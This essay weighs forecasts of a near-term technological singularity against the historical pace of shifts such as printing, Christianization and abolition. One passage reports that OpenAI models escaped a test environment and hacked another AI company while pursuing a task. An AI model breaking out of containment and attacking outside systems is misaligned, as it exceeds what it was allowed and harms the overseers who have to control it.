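# Could the Singularity Arrive Within a Few Years? Forecasts and Historical Base Rates

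## What "the singularity in a few years" predicts

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which smarter-than-human machines change the world too fast or too deeply for anyone to predict the result beforehand. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, for most of that time as something decades away. In 2026, the heads of two large AI companies said that the singularity had arrived, and the head of a third said that it was close. A group of forecasters predicted that AI would take over AI research in 2027.

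People use "the singularity" to mean several different events, some of which could happen decades apart. Before anyone can say how likely "the singularity in a few years" is, they have to define it as a prediction that can be checked.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The word "singularity" predates the theory. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh traces it to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann. They agreed that technology and human life were changing ever faster and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not go on as before. Their idea did not involve superhuman machines.

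In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. Its successor would design a better machine still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any rapid AI improvement driven by AI systems that build better AI systems. His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. Every step would still hold if each generation took twenty years to build, but progress would then be too slow to call an explosion.

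Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, kept the idea of a runaway in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but emphasized what people could foresee. He described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He allowed several routes to it besides AI, including computer networks that wake up, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain, but he considered greater-than-human intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, the world would gain a glut of technology that it never properly absorbed. If such intelligence did emerge, he expected that change would probably come faster than in any earlier technical revolution, and that humanity might enter a "Post-Human era" within months or even days of the triggering event.

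*The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes the Singularity as a period when technology changes so quickly that it permanently transforms human life. Kurzweil attributes this to exponential growth across technology, led by computing. He expects people to keep up by merging with the machines, so only humans who had not merged would experience a break in history.

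Walsh also stresses the mathematical difference between a singularity and exponential growth. The function 1/(1 − *t*) has a true singularity at *t* = 1. It equals 10 at *t* = 0.9, 100 at *t* = 0.99 and 1,000 at *t* = 0.999, and it has no value at 1. The exponential function 2^*t* equals only 2 at *t* = 1 and stays finite at every later date. Kurzweil says that his growth rates remain finite, so his curve has no special date, and somebody has to decide how steep it must be to count as a singularity.

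In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam complains that the popular meaning of the Singularity has weakened from a runaway process or a prediction horizon to merely the existence of digital minds, and he attributes much of the shift to Kurzweil's influence. That is a little unfair to Kurzweil, who distinguished human-level AI from the Singularity. In his 2005 book, as summarised in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test (its conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's) by 2029 and that the Singularity would follow in about 2045. By that account, human-level AI in 2029 would still leave the Singularity about sixteen years away.

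### Three milestones

A forecast about "the singularity" can thus mean a runaway, a horizon or a merger. It is easier to ask about events that an observer could recognise. Three such events matter here, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines two of them.

A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) is an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. The human researchers in this comparison are the best team in the world, working without any AI. The definition covers only AI research, so a SAR might be useless at other work, such as cross-examining a witness.

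A *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. This describes only the AI's abilities, so a company might have a TED-AI running internally before any accountant had lost a job to it.

*Social transformation* means that most work, institutions and daily life have visibly reorganised around AI. The related term *transformative AI* means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

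The date of each depends on different things. A SAR depends on a handful of companies that build the tool, own the data and are also its first customers. The work happens on computers, and much of it gives quick feedback, since a program runs or crashes. No regulator or voter has to approve it. Progress is limited by the supply of chips, the time experiments take, and the difficulty of teaching judgement about which experiments are worth running.

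A TED-AI must be capable in many fields, including ones where feedback is slow. A diplomat, for example, may wait ten years to learn whether a treaty was a good idea. Much of the disagreement among people who take a near-term singularity seriously is about whether a SAR could find ways around this within months. Lifland and colleagues think a SAR will likely arrive in 2027, but they give a TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

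Social transformation depends on people. Firms have to redesign jobs around the new systems, legislatures have to decide who is liable when an AI doctor makes a mistake, and workers have to build the power stations. AI might speed up parts of this, but it is harder to see how it would make elections happen sooner.

The order can also vary. Cheap, mediocre AI could reorganise office work over thirty years without a TED-AI ever existing. Walsh expected machines of superhuman intelligence within a few decades but doubted that their intelligence would undergo runaway growth. He thought the effect on society might therefore be milder than either optimists or pessimists supposed.

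Two forecasters, with numbers invented for illustration, show how much room this leaves.

| Milestone | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2027 | end of 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | mid-2028 | end of 2032 |
| Social transformation | end of 2029 | end of 2057 |

A allows six months for AI to go from being the best researcher to being the best at everything, and eighteen more for society to reorganise. B allows five years for the first step and 25 for the second. They agree on when a company could do without its human researchers, but they are 28 years apart on when ordinary life changes. Another impressive benchmark score would do almost nothing to settle their disagreement, because most of it is about how quickly courts, firms and habits change.

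### Base rates, and the two ways of forecasting

The remaining terms come from forecasting. The *inside view* is a forecast based on the details of the case at hand. For example, suppose a couple's offer on a house has just been accepted, and the agent promises them the keys in eight weeks. The agent has good reasons: the bank has approved the loan, the lawyers are prompt, and the sellers have already moved out.

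A neighbour remembers that four of the last twenty sales on the street were complete within eight weeks. Forecasting from similar past cases is called the *outside view*. The twenty sales are the *reference class*, the set of past events being counted. The share that met the deadline, 20%, is the *base rate*. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, and it serves as a starting probability.

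The couple should start at 20% and then adjust for the details of their own sale. The size of the adjustment depends on whether those details are unusual. If most of the sixteen late buyers also had an approved loan and a prompt lawyer, those facts should barely change the estimate. The fact that the house is empty may matter more. If five of the twenty houses stood empty and three of those five sales met the deadline, the base rate in this narrower class is 60%. But that rate rests on only five cases, and it would have been 40% if one more of them had been late. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains less evidence, and there is no rule for how narrow to make it.

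Choosing a reference class is harder for the singularity, because nobody has ever observed one. A forecaster could use scientific revolutions, the spread of technologies such as electricity, or the few times the world economy's growth rate changed. These classes give very different answers, and the right one for a SAR is probably wrong for social transformation.

### The claims that it has already happened

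Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, closed the keynote of Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He had debated the wording beforehand, according to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. Elon Musk announced on X that the singularity had already arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* places his post a few weeks before the most quoted claim of the year, which Sam Altman of OpenAI made on a podcast in late July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported.

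Altman had written much the same a year earlier, in a June 2025 essay that described humanity as already "past the event horizon" (The Indian Express, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*). On the podcast, he described an exponential curve with no single tipping point.

The scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had ever defined the term, and hardly anybody had asked them to. He added that Musk had also made the claim in January, and some form of it as early as 2017. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the talk as "made up", according to The Week.

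The charge is fair to Altman and Musk. Hassabis did offer a meaning when Semafor asked him, saying that in his interpretation the singularity "means the era that we're in". But this is barely a definition, because no observation could count against it.

The three milestones make the claims testable. ABC News took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself, which amounts to saying that an intelligence explosion has begun. But even Lifland and colleagues, who expect a SAR soon, did not think one had arrived in 2026. They estimate that the use of AI had made AI progress about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. That would be a big change, but still well short of the point where a company would willingly give up all its human researchers.

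A TED-AI had not arrived either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, sees the "first stirrings" of AI that improves AI, but compares working with current systems to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Unlike top experts, these systems do not keep learning as they work. Altman hardly claims that society has been transformed. In his version, as Fortune (2026) describes it, the change begins while people are still in control and daily life still seems normal. The remaining claim, that a process has started, may well be true.

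Good's argument depends on machines designing better successors, which doesn't require any machine to rewrite itself. This weakens one popular rebuttal of Altman, a commentary from the University of Sydney. The commentary takes two tests from Vinge, that the system repeatedly improves itself and that it exceeds human intelligence, and argues that current AI fails both. The reason given for the first is that a language model's network is frozen by the time anyone uses it. That is true of the individual network, but a frozen model can still help design a better successor.

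The claim also seemed more dramatic because, days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. One of Fortune's interviewees observed that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. The hack is a serious security problem, but it does not bring any of the three milestones closer.

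There is less to test in Musk's claim. It looks premature by his own standard, since he has long promised that AI will bring an age of abundance, and Marcus, also quoted in The Week, points out that this has not happened.

Hassabis's remark about the foothills does best because it doesn't claim that the singularity has arrived. He does make a prediction, though. In La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*, he says full artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the whole range of human abilities, is "very few years" away, and he expects gradual change with no one decisive day. His proposed test is to give a model only what people knew in 1901 and see whether it arrives at what Einstein published in 1905. A system that passed would be well on the way to a TED-AI. He also claims that AI will have ten times the historical impact of the Industrial Revolution,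 but that claim is about social transformation and has no date.

Marcus doubts that there will ever be one magic moment that later generations call the singularity, and he says that if there is, it will not come this decade. His reasons are almost all about society and control: employers who boast of replacing staff with AI quietly hire people back, abundance has not come, and anyone who wanted to could still switch the systems off. Most of this could still be true if a SAR arrived in 2027, in which case both his prediction and that of Lifland and colleagues would be right.

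### The date, and the objection from history

From here on, "a few years" means by the end of 2029, a little over three years from November 2026. This cutoff allows the forecasts for 2027 to be two years late, and 2029 is also Kurzweil's predicted date for a machine that passes the Turing test.

Changes in how whole societies think, work and govern themselves have usually taken generations, and sometimes centuries. A prediction that a change of that size will happen by the end of 2029 goes against nearly every precedent, so it needs evidence strong enough to outweigh them.

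Vinge partly answered this objection in 1993. He thought radical ideas that once took decades to reach the wider culture took only about eighteen months by then, and he expected the lag to keep shrinking as the Singularity approached. He also conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The objection doesn't apply equally to the three milestones. It only slightly weakens the case for a SAR by 2029, because a company can replace its researchers without society changing its mind, but it applies fully to social transformation by 2029.

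## How long past cultural and intellectual shifts took

The strongest form of the historical objection to social transformation by 2029 rests on why past shifts of that size were slow. The key invention often came early and worked well, but many steps had to follow, and most of them couldn't begin until earlier ones had finished. So even if a company builds a superhuman AI researcher next year, ordinary life should still take generations to reorganise around AI.

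The argument depends mostly on the claim about steps. If past shifts were slow only because people lacked a good enough tool, a much better tool might remove the delay. Printing is a good test case because we know when the tool arrived.

### From Gutenberg to Galileo

Ada Palmer, a Renaissance historian at the University of Chicago, describes the start of European printing in *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By 1450 Johannes Gutenberg could produce 300 copies of a book for what one copy used to cost. He printed 300 Bibles in a small landlocked German town where only priests could legally read the Bible, sold seven of them, and went bankrupt. (Palmer's figure of seven may be too low, but her dates don't depend on it.) The bank that seized his press also went bankrupt, as did his apprentices,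 who fled their debts and ended up in Venice.

Many people in Europe wanted a Bible, but they were spread across many towns, and nobody had a network for distributing mass-produced goods because almost nothing except coins was mass-produced. Venice solved part of the problem because ships from many places stopped there, so a printer could give ten Bibles to each of thirty captains, each bound for a different city. Book fairs solved more of it by letting a printer trade a thousand copies of one book for five copies each of two hundred others. Even so, printers didn't make money until the 1490s, forty years after the invention of the printing press.

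Pamphlets came next. According to *We are an information revolution species* (Palmer, 2023), Martin Luther's Ninety-Five Theses appeared in print in London only seventeen days after he issued them in Wittenberg in 1517. People in both cities could still remember when scribes spent six months on a single book. Newspapers followed, and Palmer treats all of this as one revolution that kept changing Europe for about 150 years, much as computers led to personal computers, then phones, then social media.

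Science took even longer. In Palmer's telling, Europeans needed generations to build the libraries and more generations to work out what to do with them. The Roman poet Lucretius had written that the world consists of atoms, but when the book hunter Poggio Bracciolini found his poem in the early fifteenth century, only about two dozen people could read it. By 1600 there were thirty printed editions, and perhaps 30,000 people could read it, because footnotes, glossaries and translations had opened it to people who weren't expert Latinists. Some of the new readers were medical students, who asked whether atoms might explain disease. Around the same time, Francis Bacon and Galileo were arguing for a new way of using knowledge, based on examining nature and testing what people believed about it.

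Most of these steps had nothing to do with the quality of the press, so a better press would not have saved much time. This supports the objection. But distribution took up most of the first forty years, and AI companies can already reach most of their customers over the internet. Palmer herself expects the AI revolution to go faster than printing did.

### When to start the clock

How long a shift appears to take depends on when we start counting, so we use one rule for all of them. We count from the first organised advocacy of a change, or its first practical use, until a majority of the people concerned, or the institutions that govern them, have adopted it. We don't count from a lone thinker's idea, because heliocentrism, the view that the Earth goes round the Sun, would then begin with Aristarchus in the third century BC and take nearly two thousand years.

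The printing case shows that the rule leaves room for argument. The first practical use of the press was in about 1450. In 1600, Bacon and Galileo were advocates of experimental science, but most educated people did not yet agree with them, so the shift was not complete. A reasonable end date is 1662, when Charles II of England chartered the Royal Society, a club for experimental science, which puts the length of the shift at about 210 years.

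But Palmer starts her story with the poet Petrarch. He survived the Black Death of the 1340s and concluded that Italy's rulers were selfish because they had the wrong education. He wanted to raise them on the books that had shaped Cicero. His followers spent large sums hunting for manuscripts, so this was organised advocacy. Counting from Petrarch adds a century, which brings the total to over 310 years. On the other hand, Bacon published his first major case for reforming science, *The Advancement of Learning*, in 1605. Counting from then gives only 57 years.

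These figures measure different shifts, and anyone who quotes one without saying which shift it measures can reach nearly any conclusion. Petrarch wanted virtuous princes, not experimental science, and Palmer thinks much of what came of his libraries would have horrified him. Bacon did advocate experimental science, so 57 years is a fair figure for the acceptance of experiment alone. The relevant figure for the historical objection is 210 years, which covers the longer path from the printing press to organised science.

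### Christianity and farming

Nobody counted the Christians of the Roman Empire, so any date for when they became a majority comes from a model. The sociologist Rodney Stark built the best-known one in *Conversion and Christian Growth*, the first chapter of *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). He distrusted ancient figures. The Acts of the Apostles gives a figure of 5,000 believers at a time when Jerusalem probably had no more than 20,000 inhabitants. Modern figures can be just as unreliable. When researchers checked a Toronto magazine's claim that the city had 10,000 Hare Krishna members, they found 80.

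Stark instead assumed 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and growth of 40% per decade. After *d* decades, this gives

*N* = 1,000 × 1.4^*d*

The Roman Empire had an estimated 7,500 Christians in AD 100 and about 6.3 million in 300, roughly a tenth of its population. The estimate for 350 is 33.9 million. Patheos' *Why Did Early Christianity Rise So Rapidly?* reports that Stark took this to be 56.5% of the population.

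Critics have mostly questioned the inputs. Hopkins (1998), in *Christian Number and Its Implications*, works with nearly the same curve but calls its numbers "guesstimates, not facts". He also thinks the word "Christian" was loosely defined, since church leaders could count occasional visitors, or people who still took part in pagan sacrifices and saw nothing wrong with doing both. The historian Adam Schor found that modest changes in the assumptions produce very different totals. According to History News Network's *Historian Adam Schor dives into Christianity's early days*, a model in which Christian values drive growth gives 3.5 to 34 million Christians by 350. A model in which missionaries drive it gives 5.5 to 15.8 million, never more than a third of an empire of at most 50 million people.

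Some evidence comes from outside the models. *How Christian was Fourth Century Egypt?* (Depauw and Clarysse, 2014) counts Christian names in Egyptian papyri and estimates that Christians made up 20–30% of Egypt around 313 and a majority around 350. In *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, Turchin notes that Stark chose his growth rate before he knew of Roger Bagnall's earlier count of the same kind, and that the two agree closely. Turchin then added a list of pagan and Christian office-holders from 324 to 455, which fell on the same curve. I wouldn't rely too heavily on the office-holders, since emperors picked them and a Christian emperor might well have favoured Christians. David Frankfurter's reply to Depauw and Clarysse, *Onomastic Statistics and the Christianization of Egypt* (2014), objects to the use of names because a new name doesn't show what being Christian meant to the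 family that chose it.

The duration is much more certain than the head counts. Bart Ehrman's blog post *playing with the numbers of christians* starts from about 20 followers instead of 1,000 Christians. This requires growth of 56% per decade to reach six million by 312, but barely changes the starting date. Whatever the share of Christians in 350, the emperor Theodosius made Christianity the official religion in 380, so the shift took roughly 310 to 340 years. Turchin, answering a reader, also gives about three centuries for conversion to Islam in Iran and Spain.

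Farming took about ten times as long to spread across Europe, roughly 3,500 years. According to Fort (2015), *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition across different regions*, which used dates from about 900 archaeological sites, farming began to spread from the Near East into Europe about 9,000 years ago and reached northern Europe about 5,500 years ago. The National Museum of Denmark's *Farming spreads through Europe* dates its arrival in the north somewhat earlier, to around 4000 BC. Individual regions switched much faster. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* estimates that the local change took 400 years or less in Iberia and about 600 to 800 years in Denmark.

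Farming may not belong in this comparison. Archaeologists have long argued about whether hunters learned to farm from their neighbours or farmers moved in and had more children. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) called this the main controversy about the transition. Fort found that in northern Europe and the Alps hunters mostly learned from neighbours, while migration mattered in the Balkans and central Europe. A more recent modelling paper, *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, finds only limited learning across groups. To the extent that farming spread by migration, the 3,500 years measure how fast farming families grew and moved, and are weak evidence of how slowly people accept a new way of life.

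### Abolition, the Earth's motion, and drifting continents

The abolition of slavery also took decades. Abolitionists in London formed a national committee against the slave trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed the act abolishing slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, 46 years after the committee formed. Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, in 1888, about a century after the committee formed.

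Copernicus published his case for heliocentrism in 1543. Most astronomers had probably accepted it by 1687, when Newton's *Principia* explained why the planets move as they do. The Catholic Church, its most famous institutional opponent, did not allow books to teach it as fact until 1822. So the shift took about 145 years among astronomers and nearly 280 in the Church.

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift. Most geologists rejected this for decades, then accepted its successor, plate tectonics, in the late 1960s. The whole shift took about 55 years, but the decisive evidence from the sea floor appeared only in the early 1960s, and most of the field accepted the theory within a decade. Of the slow cases, this one should worry defenders of the objection most, because the field looked stuck for forty years and then changed quickly.

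### Shifts that took a few decades or less

The Reformation spread quickly at first. Luther released his theses in 1517, and England left the Catholic Church 17 years later, in 1534. The Peace of Augsburg gave Lutheran princes in the Holy Roman Empire legal standing in 1555, 38 years after the theses. These intervals apply only to particular governments, though, and Protestants never won over a majority of western Europe.

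Japan changed even more of its institutions in about the same time. An American fleet arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open up, and some Japanese officials soon began adopting Western ships and guns. A new government took power in 1868 in the name of Emperor Meiji. It abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and compulsory schooling, and adopted a constitution in 1889. The change took 36 years from the fleet's arrival, or 21 from when the new government took power.

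The best data on fast shifts come from the Pacific. *Christianity spread faster in small, politically structured societies* (Watts, Sheehan and colleagues, 2018) compared how 70 Austronesian cultures, which speak related languages and live from Madagascar to the Pacific islands, became Christian. Half of a culture's people typically converted in under 30 years. The time ranged from less than a year to 205 years, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *How Do Religious Ideologies Spread?* (2018).

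Small populations and societies with political leaders converted to Christianity faster. Social inequality made no reliable difference, which counts against the theory that Christianity spread by appealing to people of low social status.

The length of a conversion depends on the size of the area measured. The conversions in the study run from 1668 to 1950, so the whole region took about 280 years, which is close to the figure for Rome, though a single island might have taken less than a year. The same gap appears with farming, where Iberia switched within 400 years and the continent as a whole took 3,500.

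American opinion on same-sex marriage is the usual modern example of a fast shift, but by the timing rule it took about 40 years. Gay activists in Minnesota went to court for a marriage licence in 1970. Gallup's polls cover only the last part of the shift, when support rose from 27% in 1996 to 53% in 2011. The Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationally in 2015.

### Decades to centuries

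| Shift | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming across Europe | about 7000 BC | about 3500 BC | about 3,500 years | Fort |
| Christianity in the Roman Empire | about AD 40 | 350–380 | 310–340 years | Stark's curve; Depauw and Clarysse for Egypt; decree of 380 |
| Printing to organised science | 1450 | 1662 | about 210 years | Palmer; Royal Society charter |
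| Heliocentrism among astronomers | 1543 | about 1687 | about 145 years | Books by Copernicus and Newton |
| Abolition of slavery | 1787 | 1833 (British Empire), 1888 (Americas) | 46 to 101 years | London committee; dates of the laws |
| Continental drift and plate tectonics | 1912 | late 1960s | about 55 years | Wegener's proposal; acceptance by most geologists |
| Same-sex marriage, US opinion | 1970 | 2011 | about 40 years | Minnesota case; Gallup |
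| Reformation, by government | 1517 | 1534 (England), 1555 (Holy Roman Empire) | 17 to 38 years | Luther's theses; break with Rome; Peace of Augsburg |
| Western institutions in Japan | 1853 or 1868 | 1889 | 21 to 36 years | American fleet or Meiji government; constitution |
| Christianity in a single Austronesian culture | varies | half converted | typically under 30 years | Watts and colleagues |

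Excluding farming, the shifts in large societies and whole fields took between about 20 and 340 years. Most of the ten shifts fit within about a century, and several within one working life, so it is too strong to say that such changes take centuries. The claim that they take at least decades holds up much better. The only clear exceptions are some of the fastest Austronesian conversions, and small societies tended to convert faster. No large society in the table completed its shift within ten years.

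The median of the last column, somewhere between 50 and 80 years, is not a reliable estimate of the typical duration because it depends on which cases the table includes. The table contains four cases picked because they were fast and six that people usually cite as slow. Adding another four fast cases would lower the median.

The fast cases are also poor precedents for social transformation by AI because each had an existing model to follow. Japan's reformers copied parliaments and railways that already worked elsewhere, and missionaries brought an established religion. No country has yet reorganised itself around AI, so others have no example to copy.

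The comparison seems more favorable to fast adoption of a superhuman AI researcher. An AI company is a small population with strong leadership, which is the kind of society that converted fastest in the Pacific. The analogy covers only adoption, not the time it would take to build the system.

### Problems with the sample

People picked these shifts because they turned out to matter, and this probably makes history look slower than it was. In the interview with Patel, Palmer says that "history has always moved fast" and that schoolbooks give the opposite impression because they have to cover long periods quickly. She also blames the computer game *Civilization*, where one turn lasts fifty years in antiquity and one year in modern times. Lists of great transformations omit scissors, chairs with backs and better steel, which Palmer gives as examples of the things older societies constantly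 invented and people now take for granted.

I think this is right about change in general, but it helps the case for a near singularity less than it might seem. The claim is that AI will transform society about as much as the largest shifts on record, so those shifts are the relevant ones. But nobody can be sure beforehand which changes will be large, and in 1455 the printing press looked like a bad investment.

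The table also leaves out failed shifts, so each duration is the time a shift took given that it succeeded. Petrarch's project failed, and princes raised on Cicero fought bigger and nastier wars than their grandfathers had. Another case, from a reader of Turchin's post, is Buddhism, which grew very fast in China and Japan for a time but never came close to converting everyone. Someone watching during the rapid growth could easily have predicted complete conversion. The table can therefore help estimate how long a successful shift takes, but not how often promising shifts stall.

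Some historical shifts also appear slow because they combine several developments. "The scientific revolution" covers a book trade, public libraries, new mathematics, the experimental method and the founding of scientific societies. A combined shift takes at least as long as its slowest part, and historians can always add another part. This explains much of the gap between the 57 years for Bacon's programme and the 210 years for the whole path from the printing press. These long durations are a fair comparison for social transformation, which also combines changes in work, institutions and daily life, but not for a superhuman AI researcher, which is one capability in one field.

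Finally, the ten rows in the table above are not independent evidence. The economics blog post *The spread of Christianity in Austronesian societies* (2019) explains how Watts and colleagues handled this difficulty, known as Galton's problem. Neighbouring or related cultures resemble each other, so treating them as separate cases makes a pattern look more certain than it is. The researchers used a family tree of languages to measure how closely the cultures were related, and also corrected for distance. The corrections made no difference in their data, but they probably would in the table, because printing, the Reformation and heliocentrism all belong to the same two and a half centuries of European history, and printing helped cause the Reformation.

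### The Renaissance as a feedback process

Some people read the same European history as evidence *for* a sudden takeoff. They see the centuries after Petrarch as a feedback process in which more books produced more readers, who asked questions that the old scholars hadn't thought of, and the answers went into more books. They think people also got better at learning, which sped up the next round. Berkowitz (2023), in *The Great Acceleration*, quotes a version of this argument from the writer Walter Russell Mead, who thinks progress visibly sped up over the last 700 years, beginning in western Europe, and that this "changed the way that history works".

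If that is right, the average speed of the whole process is misleading, because the slow early part took most of the time. Palmer's story can be made to fit this pattern. In the 1340s, Petrarch thought people would become virtuous by reading about virtuous Romans. In about 1513, Machiavelli proposed treating history as a casebook of what had worked and what hadn't. Bacon proposed treating nature the same way in 1605, and the Royal Society had its charter by 1662. The gaps between these dates are about 170, 90 and 57 years.

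This pattern is suggestive, but three gaps between four dates chosen in hindsight can't establish much. Different milestones would give a different pattern. Palmer would also resist the idea that Europe was stagnant and then suddenly changed. She points out that as much time passed between Petrarch and Machiavelli as between Napoleon's childhood and the first human spaceflight, and that people in the 1320s already felt nostalgic for the 1300s. Steady growth can also look sudden. In Stark's model, the number of Christians seems to explode in the third and fourth centuries, but the growth rate never changes.

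Even if the feedback was real, each turn of the loop depended on people, who had to learn to read, get hold of the books and persuade their colleagues. Even the shortest of the three gaps lasted longer than most careers. Good's intelligence explosion is a loop that runs mostly through machines. If it works, it could produce a superhuman AI researcher or a TED-AI without waiting for a new generation of students, but social transformation would still depend on people.

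Under the timing rule, a forecast for 2029 gives an end date for the AI shift, which has already begun. Researchers first organised around the goal of artificial intelligence at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counted from then, a shift that ended in 2029 would have taken 73 years, longer than half the shifts in the table. Counted from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when the general public started using such systems, it would have taken seven years, and no large society in the table has completed a shift that quickly.

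The earlier date fits the rule better, but it gives little reason to expect the end soon. By AD 200, Christianity had been spreading for about 160 years, and by Stark's figures about one Roman in 300 was a Christian. Christians did not become a majority for about another 150 years.

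## Why cultures and sciences change slowly, and when they change fast

The Roman Empire took about three centuries to become Christian. That is relevant to AI forecasts only if whatever slowed the Romans would also slow AI. If a change took a lifetime because its opponents never changed their minds and society had to wait for them to die, that delay might be a good guide to when people will accept an AI judge. It would be a poor guide to when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives, because an AI company can train a better model without waiting for opponents to die.

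### Waiting for a new generation

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question. Either supporters had changed their minds, or they had died and younger people with other views had taken their place, which sociologists call *cohort replacement*. Researchers have trouble telling the two apart with an ordinary survey because they question different people each time.

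A panel survey does better because it goes back to the same people. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used GSS panels from 2006 to 2014, which interviewed the same adults three times over four years. They took 183 measures, ranging from views on race and abortion to how often people went to church, and compared two models of a person's third answer, *y*₃:

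Active updating: *y*₃ = *y*₂ + *v*₃

Settled dispositions: *y*₃ = *U* + *v*₃

Here *v*₃ stands for whatever influenced the person around the time of the third interview. If people update, new influences become part of their view, and their second answer is the best guess at their third. If people are settled, each has a fixed leaning, *U*, formed earlier in life. News may push them away from it for a while, but they drift back, so their first answer predicts the third as well as their second does. Kiley and Vaisey therefore measured how much better the second answer predicted the third than the first did.

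For example, a survey asked 2,259 people three times whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all those changes were slips or passing moods, about half of the 257, or 129, would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. So only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. This question still showed more updating than at least three-quarters of the measures.

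About 40% of the measures showed no sign of updating. On most measures, less than 1% of people made a lasting change, and the share never exceeded 5%. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under were still updating.

The method probably understates how much people change, because it can't distinguish random mistakes in answering from a drift back to an old view. It also can't detect a shock that moves everyone in the same direction, as the arrival of very powerful AI might. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer panels that adults do change after major life transitions, which could include losing a career to AI.

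Public opinion would change slowly if it changed only through cohort replacement. As a hypothetical example, suppose adult life lasts 60 years, so that each year one adult in 60 dies and is replaced by someone turning 18. Suppose also that 20% of today's adults would let an AI system decide small court claims, that 80% of new adults would, and that nobody ever changes their mind. Support would then rise by one percentage point a year, from 20% today to about 23% by the end of 2029, and would reach 50% after 30 years.

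Opinion can move much faster than that. American support for same-sex marriage rose by 26 points between 1996 and 2011. With the same turnover, only a quarter of adults would have been replaced in those 15 years. Even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and every newcomer had supported it, turnover alone would have raised support by at most 25 points, so many people must have changed their minds. All six measures of attitudes to gay rights in Kiley and Vaisey's panels, which cover the end of that period, also showed updating. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that intense public attention and a shift among political leaders made people unusually open to revising their views. Support for legalising marijuana also grew a lot, but mostly through cohort replacement.

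AI gets at least as much public attention as gay marriage did, so opinion about it might change quickly too. It could change in either direction, though, and leaders who turned against AI could presumably persuade many voters to do the same.

Kiley and Vaisey also found that changes in what people do are more likely to last than changes in what they privately think. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there who keep them coming. AI could change daily routines well before it changes attitudes. An employee whose firm has moved all its records into an AI system will probably still be using it next year, whatever they think of it. So cohort replacement would slow the parts of social transformation that need people's approval, such as new laws, more than the parts that only need them to comply, and it wouldn't slow the building of a SAR.

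### Does science have to wait for funerals?

The physicist Max Planck thought science had the same problem. He wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, even a brilliant AI researcher's discoveries might not be accepted until a new generation of human scientists replaced the current one.

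Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still doing research. They used a program that groups papers by topic to find 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. Because most subfields eventually decline whether or not anybody dies, they compared how the number of papers changed in these subfields and in 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

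After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison group would suggest, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive, and within five years these newcomers' gains had made up for the collaborators' losses. The extra papers were also unusually well cited. By the paper's estimates, the number among the most cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise.

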